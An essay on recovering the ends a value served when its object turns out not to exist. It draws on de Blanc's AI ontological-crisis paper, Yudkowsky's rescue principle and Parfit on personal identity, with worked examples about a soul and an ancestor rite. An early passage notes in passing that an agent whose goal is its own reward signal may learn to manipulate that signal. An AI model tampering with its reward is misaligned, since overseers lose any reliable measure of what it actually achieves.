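# Recovering the ends a value served when its object turns out not to exist

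## Values whose object turns out not to exist

Functional recovery is a strategy for people, or other agents, who discover that something they valued does not exist. They ask what the missing thing did for them and try to preserve that. Whether the strategy works is a question partly for philosophy and partly for agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals, beliefs and rational choice in any agent, human or artificial.

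A woman might organise her life around the fate of her soul. She believes that this immaterial part of her will outlive her body and that her conduct decides what becomes of it. So she prays every morning, goes to confession, visits a brother she finds tiresome, and once turned down a good job because it would have required her to lie. In middle age she comes to believe that there are no souls. Her brother and the church are still there, but she has lost her reason for most of what she did.

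Her *world model*, or ontology, is the set of things and relations that she takes to exist and uses to predict and evaluate outcomes. Her old one contained neighbours, churches, souls and a heaven, and her new one no longer contains souls or a heaven. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes an agent prefers. Hardly anyone consults such a rule, but theorists find it useful because writing one requires them to state which features of the world a goal refers to. Her utility function refers to souls, so the soul is the *object* of her value, meaning the thing, real or supposed, that she values.

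An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goals refer to things that its new world model lacks. Ordinary disappointment is milder. A gardener whose roses die in a frost still believes that roses exist and knows what it would take to have some again.

It also matters whether she valued the soul for its own sake. A thing has *final value* when it is valuable for its own sake (agent-foundations writers say "terminal value"), and *instrumental value* when it brings about something else that the agent values. Confession had instrumental value for her, since she went for the good of her soul. When an object with only instrumental value turns out not to exist, the agent still has the end and needs another means to it. A farmer who stops believing in the rain god still wants rain. The loss is more serious when the missing object seemed to be the end itself. But one object can have both kinds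 of value, and people are often poor judges of which they have in mind. Functional recovery depends on the possibility that something she took for a pure end may also have been serving other ends.

### De Blanc's translation problem

The term "ontological crisis" comes from AI research. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers a programmer who defines an agent's utility function over the states of a model that the programmer understands. A capable agent will later replace that model with a better one, and the utility function may not apply to the new model's states. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

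One could avoid the trouble by stating the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same through any change of model. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark considered stating goals in purely physical quantities such as energy or entropy. He argued that such goals stay well defined however much the agent learns, but that nobody has found one that is also desirable. He too used souls as his example. An AI with the goal of maximising the number of humans whose souls go to heaven begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark asked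 "Now what?" and left the question open.

De Blanc's own proposal was to translate states of the new model, $O_1$, into states of the old model, $O_0$, which the utility function $U$ takes as inputs. If a map $\phi$ sends each state of $O_1$ to a state of $O_0$, or to a probability distribution over several, then $U \circ \phi$, which translates first and then evaluates, is a utility function for the new model. De Blanc wanted $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and to be nearly one-to-one whenever the models are nearly the same.

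To find such a map, de Blanc looked for a pair, $\phi$ and a return map, that would let each model simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, simulating an action there, and translating the result back should give the same result as the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensations. He added up the disagreements using Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and had a program search for maps that made the total small.

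He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

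Both corridors contain a right-hand end, so the example does not test what happens when the object is missing. De Blanc did not work through such a case, but a small one can be solved by hand. Suppose the old model has two hidden states, saved and damned, which feel the same to the agent. Praying leads to the saved state, which is worth 1, and sinning leads to the damned state, which is worth 0. The new model has a single state, in which the agent goes on living whatever it does. The map must send that state to "saved" with some probability $p$ and to "damned" with probability $1-p$. The total disagreement is then $2\ln(1/p) + 2\ln(1/(1-p))$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. Prayer and sin now both have a utility of one half, so the utility function no longer guides the agent.

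The result changes if the new model also distinguishes "prayed last" from "sinned last". These two states behave just as saved and damned did, so the map matches the two pairs perfectly, and the agent goes on pursuing prayer, now for its own sake. This output is correct for a method that looks only at the structure of the models. But whether the woman should accept it depends on what she cared about in caring for her soul, which that structure does not settle.

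### Objects that change their description and objects that vanish

In December 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and ethics, argued that people face the same problem as de Blanc's agents. He imagined a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics, with crude psychology for the people and pets, and its utility function takes a list of these objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function then gets input of the wrong type and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

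Dai thought that human values also presuppose an everyday model, one that divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and treats pain like a tag attached to a person. None of these is basic in physics. He suggested that people avoid the robot's fate by keeping their old model and values and using physics only for particular purposes.

The coins in the house still exist, however. They are arrangements of particles, and an engineer could in principle write a test for which arrangements count as coins. Similarly, when chemists worked out that water is H₂O, people who valued water did not have to start valuing something else. Phlogiston, by contrast, turned out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off phlogiston, but their successors explained burning as combination with oxygen, and nothing in the later chemistry is phlogiston under a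 new description.

Some philosophers used the causal theory of reference to argue that "water" meant H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. On this theory, a word refers to whatever its users were actually in contact with, whatever they believed about it. Gouvêa and Brigandt point out in *Conceptual Change* that this project owed more to abstract commitments to scientific realism than to the history of how scientists' concepts change. That history is untidy. The "dephlogisticated air" that phlogiston chemists prepared and breathed was oxygen, so even a mistaken vocabulary can refer to real things.

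Still, the difference matters for values. A reader who replied to Dai argued that it is far harder to cope with a part of one's world model that is not real than with a part that is real but not fundamental. Anything real can be described in more basic terms, so any goal that mentions only real things can in principle be rewritten in those terms. The soul has no such description, because no arrangement of particles corresponds to what the woman took her soul to be. Her value therefore cannot be transferred to anything more basic.

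Dai doubted that the rewriting is easy even for real things. He asked what makes it true that there is an apple on the table, and whether an apple carved from marble or one in virtual reality would count. The answer rarely matters for apples, though a lot depends on what counts as pain. This is a fair objection about where to draw a line among things that exist, but in the woman's case the object does not exist.

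Some cases lie in between. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes an AI whose programmer thought in Newtonian terms and held that only people who exist now matter morally. Relativity contains no universal "now". The closest match is the time coordinate of the AI's current reference frame, but then two copies of the AI moving at different speeds could disagree by centuries about whether a distant person counts yet. People in far galaxies could even gain and lose moral relevance as the Earth turns. The post compares this closest match with options that serve whatever led the programmer to adopt the rule, one of which is to abandon the rule if it would not accomplish that. Although "the present" has too many candidates and the soul has none, resemblance to the old idea is a poor guide in both cases, so it is natural to ask what purpose the idea served.

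### How bad it is to lose one's faith

The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as "a clear example" of such a crisis. In its account, the believer's goals become obsolete, perhaps even nonsensical, and she has to rebuild her preferences to fit her new picture of the world. Dai doubted that deconversion is an ontological crisis, and thought it a mild one if it is, because a world of oneself, other people and matter can be treated as the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. A world of particles differs far more from both.

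A reader objected with the case of a believer who ranks God's displeasure as worse than any amount of any other evil. If God doesn't exist, all of this person's choices turn on considerations that had never settled one before. The reader also imagined someone who derives every duty from the rule that one ought to do what God wants, and who is then left with no rule. Dai questioned whether anyone has values like these, given how often religious people break what they take to be God's commands. He thought it likelier that God's pleasure is one consideration among many, and that people fall back on the others when it becomes untenable.

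The two sides are partly counting different things. Dai counts the categories in the world model, of which only one is lost, while the forum entry counts the believer's goals that depended on that category, which may be most of them. A term in a utility function that takes the same value in every outcome, as the number of saved souls does if there are no souls, doesn't affect any comparison, so the remaining terms decide. A believer with strong attachments to family, work and fairness will therefore choose much as before, while one whose attachments all depended on the soul will have little left to choose by. Dai's point about broken commandments is some evidence that most believers are of the first kind, though not strong evidence, since people also break rules that they sincerely put first.

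The philosopher Guy Kahane gives some support to the gloomier view. In *If Nothing Matters*, he writes that the feeling that nothing matters is most acute in the modern era, with the rise of natural science and the decline of religious belief. But this remark about a period does not show how an individual deconversion usually goes. The reader who called absence the harder problem added that people who stop believing in God do manage it.

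The woman is near the bad end of the range, because she had traced so much of her conduct to her soul. But Dai's observation helps her too. Her brother, her promises and her habit of examining her behaviour are still in the new model, and she has several ways to go on from there.

- She can drop the value and let her other concerns decide, as Dai expects most former believers to do.
- She can keep it unchanged and go on looking for the soul, much as an agent described in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) may go on learning about its environment in the hope of finding something that matches its goal.
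- She can keep the soul as a fiction and live as though she had one.
- She can move the value to the nearest existing thing, perhaps the mental continuity that many philosophers of personal identity put in the soul's place.
- She can ask what caring for her soul did for her, and preserve that.

The last of these, functional recovery, is the subject from here on. It is closely related to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the rescue principle. Functional recovery can give a different answer from a search for the nearest existing thing. The closest thing to a soul may well be a mind. But if belief in the soul mainly gave her a reason to be honest when nobody was watching, then she needs to preserve that honesty, and a theory of mind may not help her do it.

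## The recovery procedure, step by step

The steps of functional recovery are easiest to follow in an example. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth described a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are. He asked what an AI serving this person should do if there are no ghosts. Abram Demski pointed out that the example looks harmless, since nobody needs to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist, so in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* he made the ghosts matter more. In his version, almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and appeals to them to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives.

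Suppose a man in this community has taken part in a yearly rite for the ancestors all his life, then comes to believe that there are no ghosts. He can go through five steps.

1. He lists what, in his old model, the ancestors and the rite brought about. His list has the ancestors' happiness, a good harvest, the smell of incense, a gathering of the whole family, and an evening on which they remember their dead.
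2. He marks the effects that he valued for their own sake. The incense gets no mark, because he burned it only to please the ancestors.
3. He strikes out the effects that could exist only through the ancestors, along with anything he wanted only for the sake of those. The ancestors' happiness goes, and the incense goes with it. The harvest stays, since he still needs to eat, though the ancestors never had anything to do with it.
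4. He looks for a carrier for each effect that remains, meaning something in the new model that can fill the role. Irrigation may do for the harvest. Any occasion that brings the relatives together will do for the gathering.
5. He states what is left over, which is whatever he valued for its own sake and can find no carrier for.

The last step, recording what was lost, guards against the temptation to find a replacement for every end. Demski observed that there may be no good translation between two world models, and in that case he would like an agent to fail gracefully instead of using the best translation available. De Blanc's method, by contrast, always returns some map, however poor. A man who records that nothing replaces the happiness of his ancestors at least avoids convincing himself that the dinner he now gives is the same thing.

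### The rite and the dinner

Demski's example has no numbers, but adding some will show how much depends on the second step. This version leaves out the harvest and the incense. The rite takes 3 in money and effort, and gives 6 in ancestors' happiness, 4 in gathering and 4 in remembrance. A plain family dinner takes 1 and gives 4 in gathering and 1 in remembrance, since somebody usually mentions a grandparent. While the man believes in the ancestors, the rite scores 6 + 4 + 4 − 3 = 11 and the dinner scores 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so he holds the rite.

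Without the ancestors, the 6 disappears. If remembrance is a final value for him, the rite scores 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 and the dinner still scores 4, so he should keep holding the rite, though its benefit is smaller. If remembrance mattered to him only because the ancestors enjoyed it, its value disappears too. The rite then scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the dinner scores 4 − 1 = 3, so he should stop holding the rite.

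He may also have valued remembrance partly for itself. If $w$ is the share of its value that was final, the rite scores $1 + 4w$ and the dinner $3 + w$, so the rite scores higher only when $w$ is greater than two thirds. $w$ could not have been inferred from his earlier choices between the two, because while he believed in the ancestors, remembrance was worth 4 at the rite and 1 at the dinner, and the totals were 11 and 4, whether he wanted it for itself or for them.

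The fourth step can also turn up options that he had no reason to consider before. Part of the rite's cost went on things that only the ancestors were supposed to enjoy. Suppose a dinner at which the older relatives tell stories about the dead costs 2 and gives 4 in gathering and 4 in remembrance. In the old model it would have scored 6, well below the rite. Now it scores 6 if remembrance is a final value, which beats both the rite and the plain dinner. If remembrance is not a final value, it scores 2, which is better than the rite but worse than the plain dinner. Either way, the rite is no longer the best option, but what should replace it depends on which ends were final.

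In his essay and an exchange with readers, Demski described four ways a real person might respond to the news. Each amounts to a different set of marks in the second step, or a different view of what to strike out in the third.

| Response | What still counts | Rite | Plain dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every value that the ancestors justified | Neither gathering nor remembrance, if the ancestors justified both | −3 | −1 |
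| Keep the same values without the ancestors | Gathering and remembrance | 5 | 4 |
| Keep the same values, with a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy | All three, if the abstract idea counts in full | 11 | 4 |
| Keep most of them, and revise where ancestor worship distorted the rest | Gathering, and remembrance if it passes | 5 or 1 | 4 or 3 |

The man who gives up everything should hold neither event, since both now have only drawbacks. Demski imagined that such a person would still enjoy beauty, physical pleasure and dancing, but would no longer much value truth, life, family or diligence. This response wrongly assumes that a value's justification is always its whole source. Someone may have said he loved family gatherings because of the ancestors, but would have loved them without that belief.

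The fourth response is the closest to functional recovery because it goes through the values one at a time. But Demski suggested sorting them by what the person would have come to value without the ghosts, which is different from what he now values for its own sake. A man might care about remembrance for its own sake today even though he would never have come to care about it without the rite.

A reader of Demski's essay thought the problem contrived because most of a person's values don't depend on the missing object, which is much the same reason Dai gave about deconversion. The gathering in the example is one such value, and it keeps its 4 in every row but the first. Demski acknowledged that a believer may already have settled views about what to do if there are no ghosts, in which case there is no great difficulty. His harder case is the person who wouldn't know what to do with himself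 and wouldn't trust his first reaction to be a good one. That person needs help with the second step, which a calculation can't provide.

### Heat, caloric and the principle of rescue

Yudkowsky set out his rescue principle in *Rescuing the utility function*, a 2016 essay for the website Arbital. He modelled it on the rule that a new scientific theory must still reproduce the old observations. For example, an astronomy that puts the Sun at the centre must still explain why the Sun appears to rise and set. Similarly, he thinks a new theory of what things consist of should by default leave people's values unchanged.

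He illustrates this with an imaginary species that values warmth as an end. Its members want the world outside them to be warm, just as people want their friends to be happy and not merely to seem happy. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't evoke a feeling of warmth, so a member of the species may conclude that heat doesn't exist and that everyone's sensation of it has been an illusion.

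Yudkowsky replies that this person has mistaken a value judgement for a discovery. Physicists showed that heat is not basic, but they did not show that only basic things are worth wanting. Human emotions respond to the picture of the world that people are born with, in which warmth has no parts, so they naturally don't respond to a picture learned later. The remedy is to connect the two pictures by imagining warmth whenever one imagines disordered kinetic energy. He denies that this is self-deception or a consolation prize, because the motion of the particles is the heat, and the warm water has as much of it as it ever did.

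Yudkowsky's general rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. But if the species had grouped the heat of chilli peppers with the heat of a fireplace, it would find two different things underneath and have to decide whether to value both. He also suggests checking that the rescued value looks like what a person would have taken for granted if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it.

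The default covers coins, water and heat because each is made of something. It doesn't cover ancestors who watch over the family, because they aren't made of anything and so there is no Y to pass their value to. Yudkowsky comes nearer to this case with caloric, the fluid that many scientists once took heat to be. He supposes that somebody believed in caloric and then adopted an explicit moral theory that caloric was what made warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, this person could give up on warmth, or look for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. He could also return to the feeling about warmth that he had before he heard of any fluid and attach it to kinetic energy, which Yudkowsky calls rewinding.

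Yudkowsky treats belief in God the same way. On a divine command theory, an act is good because God wants it. Someone who held this theory and then came to believe that there is no God could lament a gap that nothing can fill, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that came before the theory and find out what those apply to in a world without God. He expects a confused person to find the third option most appealing and the first least appealing.

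Rewinding has a limit, however, because there may be no earlier state to go back to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the feeling that right action consists in obeying a Hive Queen who knows everything. They begin to suspect that she doesn't. Because no theory led them to this feeling, they cannot undo a mistaken step. They might decide that commands are valid when they come from a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. (He thinks it likeliest that they would ask the queen.)

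Rewinding isn't always necessary when a moral theory seems to conflict with physics, either. His example is Alice, who believes in private property and is disturbed to learthat property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. Her theory never depended on a false belief about what property consists of, so she can keep all of it and say that people own changeable collections of atoms. Divine command theory calls for rewinding because it grew out of a factual mistake and saving it would mean stretching it a long way.

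### Earlier feelings and present ends

Rewinding and functional recovery give the same result for heat, and they seem to be the same strategy unless the person's values have changed along the way. In rewinding, he goes back to a feeling he had before the false belief. In functional recovery, he starts from what he values when he learns that the object doesn't exist, and asks which parts of it he wanted for their own sake.

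Before anyone told him about ghosts, the man who held the rite was a child who missed his grandmother and liked a crowded table. He came to care about great-great-grandparents he had never met only because he helped to feed them every year, and he now cares about their memory for its own sake. If he rewinds strictly, he drops this concern because he reached it through a factual mistake, and the rite scores 1 to the dinner's 3. If he asks what he valued about the rite, he keeps it, and the rite scores 5 to the dinner's 4.

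Yudkowsky leaves open how strictly to rewind and lists three possible rules. One could keep explicit moral theories unless that involves an enormous stretch, distrust the theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings that came before any theory. He offers a good argument against the third rule. Babies are not born with the conviction that all sapient beings should have rights, and people may have arrived at it partly by believing that God created all souls equal, so anyone who rewound past that belief could lose the conviction too. But he also thinks people are so bad at systematising morality that most of their explicit theories are incoherent, evil or both, and a rule that preserves those theories would preserve the bad ones.

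Functional recovery shares this second problem. The rite may also have taught the man to look down on families without famous ancestors, and he may now do so as an end in itself. If he went only by his present final values, he would keep this contempt along with the remembrance. He needs some other reason to drop it, such as its effect on his neighbours.

Asking what the rite was for can also turn up effects that rewinding would miss. Perhaps the rite stopped cousins from going to court over land, since they had to face each other across a table once a year. Someone who asked what the rite was for might well mention this, but rewinding would not recover it because none of the man's early feelings corresponds to it. It is also unclear whether the man ever valued this effect.

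### Whether consistency can decide

Yudkowsky argues that an agent won't find out whether to rescue a value or give it up just by trying to be consistent. He compares three agents. The first is confused about warmth and knows it. The second has erased every feeling about warmth and does not want any back. The third values disordered kinetic energy in the way that people value warmth. The second and third are both *reflectively consistent*, which means that neither, on considering its own values, wants to change them. A wish for consistency therefore gives the first agent a reason to change, but no way to choose which of the other two to become.

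The ancestor example supports this. If remembrance is a final value, the dinner with stories scores 6, the rite 5 and the plain dinner 4. If it is not, the plain dinner scores 3, the dinner with stories 2 and the rite 1. Each ranking is complete and consistent, and each agent would lose by its own standards if it took on the other's values. The first would switch from dinners with stories (6) to plain dinners (4), and the second from plain dinners (3) to dinners with stories (2).

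Consistency still matters after the second step. If the man says that he wanted remembrance only to please the ancestors, and that there are no ancestors to please, he cannot then give remembrance as his reason for paying for the rite. The scores are calculated from the marks, but the marks themselves have to be decided some other way.

Yudkowsky therefore argues for rescue by appealing to people who are still confused. He says it does not seem especially sensible to become an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. This appeal is strong against someone who throws out every value whose object is not basic to physics, because happiness, friendship and nearly everything else people care about would go too. It is much weaker in the case of the ancestors. A man who gives them up completely still values having his family at the table, so he is in no danger of valuing nothing. He may reasonably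 decide that the part of the rite meant for the ancestors was worth having only if there were ancestors.

Yudkowsky also concedes that the "should" in his principle is itself one of the ideas that need rescuing. He grants that someone could call this circular, and answers that one could equally call it self-consistent. By his own argument, self-consistency is weak support, since the agent who gives up is self-consistent too. That leaves only the principle's intuitive appeal, which varies with how much the agent stands to lose.

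### Imperfect occupants

In the fourth step the man looks for something in the new model that can fill a role from the old one, and he will rarely find a perfect fit. The philosopher David Lewis (1972) illustrates how names can depend on roles in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, where a detective in a country house explains a murder with a long story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. The listeners know only what the story says about them, such as that Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 and X fired three shots through the French windows. The names refer to whoever filled the roles, so if Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, they are X, Y and Z, and if nobody did anything of the sort, the names refer to no one.

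But the detective may have made a small mistake. Perhaps Y went to the attic at 11:37. Then the detective's story is true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that Y does not exist. Lewis held that the names should go to the people who come nearest to filling the roles, provided that one set comes nearest and is near enough. In *Reduction of Mind*, he applied the idea to beliefs, pains and other mental states. He advised that when a role has only an imperfect occupant, we should "satisfice", that is, give the name to a state that deserves it well enough. If nothing comes anywhere near filling the role, the name has no referent. He thought the boundary vague, and gave "dephlogisticated air" as a borderline case, where it may be indeterminate whether the phrase refers to oxygen or to nothing.

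Much the same choice arises with moral terms. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith argued that judgements about what is right presuppose certain principles of reason, and that if there are no such principles, these judgements are all strictly speaking false. One could then accept John Mackie's error theory, on which moral judgements are systematically mistaken. Smith noted that one could also conclude that rightness isn't everything we thought it was, and carry on with a revised idea of it.

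The person who has to decide therefore has some say in how imperfectly something can fill the role and still count as its occupant. For names, the natural measure is how much of the old story stays true. In the man's story, his ancestors founded the family, their descendants can remember them, and they watch and enjoy the rite. The first two parts are true of the real dead. By this measure they fill a good part of the role, and he might say that his ancestors exist after all but don't watch the rite.

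For values the count is misleading, because some parts of a role matter far more than others. Demski's essay discusses a useful comparison, depression, which people speak of as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. If they are right, nothing fills the role of the single cause, but the reason to cure depression was the suffering, which is still there. The dead ancestors fall short in only one respect, that they can't enjoy anything, but that was the part worth 6. So the man should look for a carrier for each effect separately, since he can remember the real dead but can't please them.

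This matters if he responds by keeping a more abstract idea of making his ancestors happy. Let $q$ be the fraction of the old value that he credits to these abstract ancestors, and suppose that he wanted remembrance only for their sake. The rite then scores $4 + 10q - 3 = 1 + 10q$, and the plain dinner scores $4 + q - 1 = 3 + q$. With $q = 1$ he gets back his old totals of 11 and 4, and with $q = 0$ he gets 1 and 3. The rite scores higher whenever $q$ is greater than 2/9, so a man who is fond of it could justify keeping it by slightly overrating how much the abstract ancestors resemble the old ones. One check is to ask what would have to happen in the world for the abstract ancestors to be happier. If his only answer is that the family meets, he has already counted the gathering. If he answers that the family remembers them, he values remembrance for its own sake after all, and should go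 back and mark it as such.

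## A worked case: from the soul to the continuing person

The woman who stopped believing in souls can go through the same five steps as the man with the ancestors, but her list will take longer to draw up. In her old model the soul did at least five things:

- It would outlive her body.
- It made her at fifty the same person as the girl she was at five.
- It made her answerable for what she had done, since the soul that God would judge was the soul that had acted.
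- It gave her the same worth as everyone else, because each person had one soul and none counted for more than another.
- It ensured that there was exactly one of her, because nobody could divide or copy a soul.

If one thing in her new model did all five, she could put it in the soul's place and carry on as before. The best candidate philosophers have found does some of them well and others not at all.

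### How Locke separated the person from the soul

The search for a replacement for the soul began with John Locke, who believed that the soul is very probably immaterial. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he argued that nobody can prove this, since God could have given matter the power to think. But he held that "the great ends of morality and religion" were secure without a proof, because the God who made people conscious in this world can make them conscious again in another, and reward or punish them there. According to an essay on survival in Boston Review, Locke's whole account of persons was meant to leave room for the Day of Judgment whether or not there are immaterial souls.

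Locke had in effect already done part of the recovery. He asked which ends depended on the soul being immaterial and found that the important ones did not, though they did depend on God. His answer suits a believer who has doubts only about the soul, but it is less useful to the woman, who no longer believes in heaven.

Locke's treatment of accountability is more useful to her. In a chapter he added to the second edition in 1694, he defined a person as a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit to agents. He argued that sameness of consciousness makes someone the same person over time, so a past action is theirs if their consciousness reaches back to it.

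He supported this with imaginary cases that vary the soul and the consciousness separately. In one, your soul once belonged to Socrates, but you remember nothing he did. Locke thought you would have no more reason to regard Socrates' actions as your own than those of anyone else who ever lived. In another, one consciousness passes from one soul to another, so there are two souls but only one person. He also imagined a single body with two consciousnesses that share no memories, one active by day and the other by night, and held that the day-man and the night-man are two people even if they have the same soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, this was a bold step, since Plato, Descartes and many others had held that nobody could be a person without an immaterial soul.

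Souls exist in all these cases, so the woman could have worked through them before she lost her faith. She could have asked whether she would accept the blame for a fourteenth-century forger's lies if she learned that she had his soul. If not, the soul was never what made her answerable. She had assumed that it brought her memories and intentions with it, and her new model still includes them. Some scholars read Locke as describing only how people judge that someone is the same person, not what being the same person is. The transfer works on that reading too, since anyone who assigns blame has to go by what people can judge.

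But consciousness determines only who should answer for an action. The woman's old model also included a judge, and Locke's account doesn't provide a replacement.

### Relation R

Locke's account has a well-known gap, which Thomas Reid pointed out in the eighteenth century. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging, and as an old general he remembers what he did as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy.

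Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a version of Locke's view that avoids this problem. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy even though he doesn't remember the flogging.

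*Relation R* is connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause, and Parfit counted any cause as the right kind. So if a machine destroyed the woman's body and built an exact copy on Mars from a recording, R would hold between her and the copy.

Over a long life, one part of R can hold fully while the other weakens. Suppose a person keeps 60 of her 100 most distinctive traits between the ages of 25 and 50, and 60 of the 100 she has at 50 until she is 75. The 40 traits she loses in the second period could all be ones she had at 25, leaving only 20 of the original 100. She would still be fully continuous with her younger self, but only weakly connected to her.

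### Parfit's fission case

If R always linked one earlier person to one later person, there would be little reason to distinguish it from identity. Parfit used an imaginary operation to show how the two could differ. Suppose the two hemispheres of the woman's brain are so alike that either could sustain her whole mental life.

1. Surgeons move one hemisphere into a new body and destroy the other. The person who wakes up has her memories, character and plans, so R holds between them, and most people would say that she has survived.
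2. The same would be true if the surgeons had moved only the other hemisphere.
3. Now they move both, into two bodies. Call the people who wake up Left and Right. Each is related to her just as the lone survivor was in the simpler operations.
4. She cannot be both of them. If she is Left and she is also Right, then Left is Right, but Left and Right are two people who can sit in different rooms.
5. She cannot be just one of them, because there is nothing to favour Left over Right.
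6. So she is neither, and strictly speaking she has ceased to exist.
7. But her relation to Left contains everything that it contained when Left was the only survivor. The presence of Right in another room takes nothing from it. So she still has whatever made it worth surviving in the simpler operations.

Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. On a simplified version of his view, identity is R plus uniqueness, the condition that R holds to only one later person. Ordinary survival has both, fission has R without uniqueness, and death has neither. If the woman wanted identity, she should think fission as bad as death, because she stops existing either way. Boston Review's version adds a nurse whom she could bribe to drop one of the hemispheres on the floor. The bribe would preserve her identity, but only by ensuring that her psychology continued in one person instead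 of two. On Parfit's view identity matters only as a means, like a corkscrew, which someone with a butler to open the wine can do without.

Parfit claims that identity gets no mark of its own in the second step of the recovery procedure. This claim depends on the end of his argument, where one could object that uniqueness also matters for its own sake. The woman might hate the thought of two people having an equal claim to her brother, even if they could settle the practical arrangements. That would not be confused, and it would give her some reason to pay the nurse. But she would have to care about uniqueness enormously to think fission as bad as death. The case is strong evidence that R provides most of what people want from survival, and weaker evidence that identity adds nothing.

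David Lewis resisted the conclusion in another way, proposing that two people had shared the woman's body all along and that the operation merely separated them. Each then survives, so identity and R always coincide. Mark Johnston (2024), in *Surviving Death, Again*, objects that the number of people in a room today should not depend on what happens later.

### Which roles R can fill

R gives the woman most of what she wanted from being the same person over time, including her memories, her unfinished projects and her friendships. It may also do this no worse than the soul did. Berger argues in *A Dilemma for the Soul Theory of Personal Identity* that souls either change over time or don't. If they change, we need to explain what makes a changed soul the same soul, which is the same question we had about persons. If they don't change, it is unclear why a particular soul should stay with a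 particular body. Berger concludes that even if souls exist, they explain personal identity no better than bodies or minds do.

He also asks what prevents a soul from dividing in two. Believers can reply that souls are not the kind of thing that divides, but this assumes an account of what makes a soul the same soul without giving one. So the woman's old guarantee that there was only one of her was just an assumption about souls. In her new model, there is only one of her because no surgeon can do what Parfit described. This is enough for daily life, but advances in medicine could change it.

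R also supports accountability, but in degrees. A soul was wholly present at every age, so a sin the woman committed at twenty was as much hers at seventy as on the day she committed it. Connectedness weakens over time, and Parfit thought that a convict who is now only weakly connected to himself at the time of his crime may deserve less punishment for it. The woman might welcome this argument when it lessens her own guilt, but like it less when somebody who wronged her in childhood uses it to lessen theirs.

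R could in principle carry her past death, since a God who wanted to bring her back would need only some way for her psychology to continue, not a soul or her original atoms. The futurist Ray Kurzweil hopes that uploading a mind to a computer will do the same. Without either, R ends with her brain, apart from a few weak connections. Friends may keep some of her opinions and finish something she had started. Parfit found some comfort in such connections and wrote that his death seemed to him "less bad". But if the woman expected to meet her dead parents, these connections are no substitute, and she should record that as a loss in the fifth step. As Berger notes, a person might believe in souls only for the sake of an afterlife, even if souls explained nothing about identity during life, which suggests that the afterlife and identity during life were separate ends to begin with.

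R also can't be the basis of equal worth. Having a soul was all-or-nothing, but people differ greatly in how connected they are to their own past and future. If a person's worth depended on R, a man with advanced dementia would count for less than his nurse. Locke's definition has the same problem, because newborn babies don't reason or reflect. John Rawls pointed out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that some properties are all-or-nothing even though they rest on something that varies. For example, every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however far it is from the centre. The property that gives people equal worth might be that their lives can go well or badly for them. Johnston proposes that it is being a conscious subject who values things and can act to secure them. Either property would cover most people, but neither clearly covers someone in a permanent coma, who on the old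 view had a soul like anyone else's.

Johnston also argues that accounts like Parfit's cause trouble for moral status. If a person is just a long series of connected mental and physical states, then each shorter stretch of the series, which he calls a *personite*, is very like a person too. If someone spends a painful year in treatment so that she can enjoy the next thirty, a personite that lasts only for that year has all the pain and none of the benefit. When a man goes to prison at forty for a crime he committed at thirty, a personite that began at thirty-five suffers for something that happened before it existed. Johnston thinks morality becomes unworkable if there are personites. One could reply that only the longest series counts, but then something besides R has to explain why.

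Lewis thought that something can fill a role imperfectly but still well enough to keep the name. Here, though, no single thing comes close to filling all five roles.

### The argument from below

So far the woman has assumed that when she stops believing in the soul, she must find something else to justify her concern for people, including herself. Parfit had a second argument for R that seems to support this, and it doesn't rely on imagined surgery. He claimed that personal identity just consists in certain other relations holding. If so, he thought, those relations must be what matters, not identity itself.

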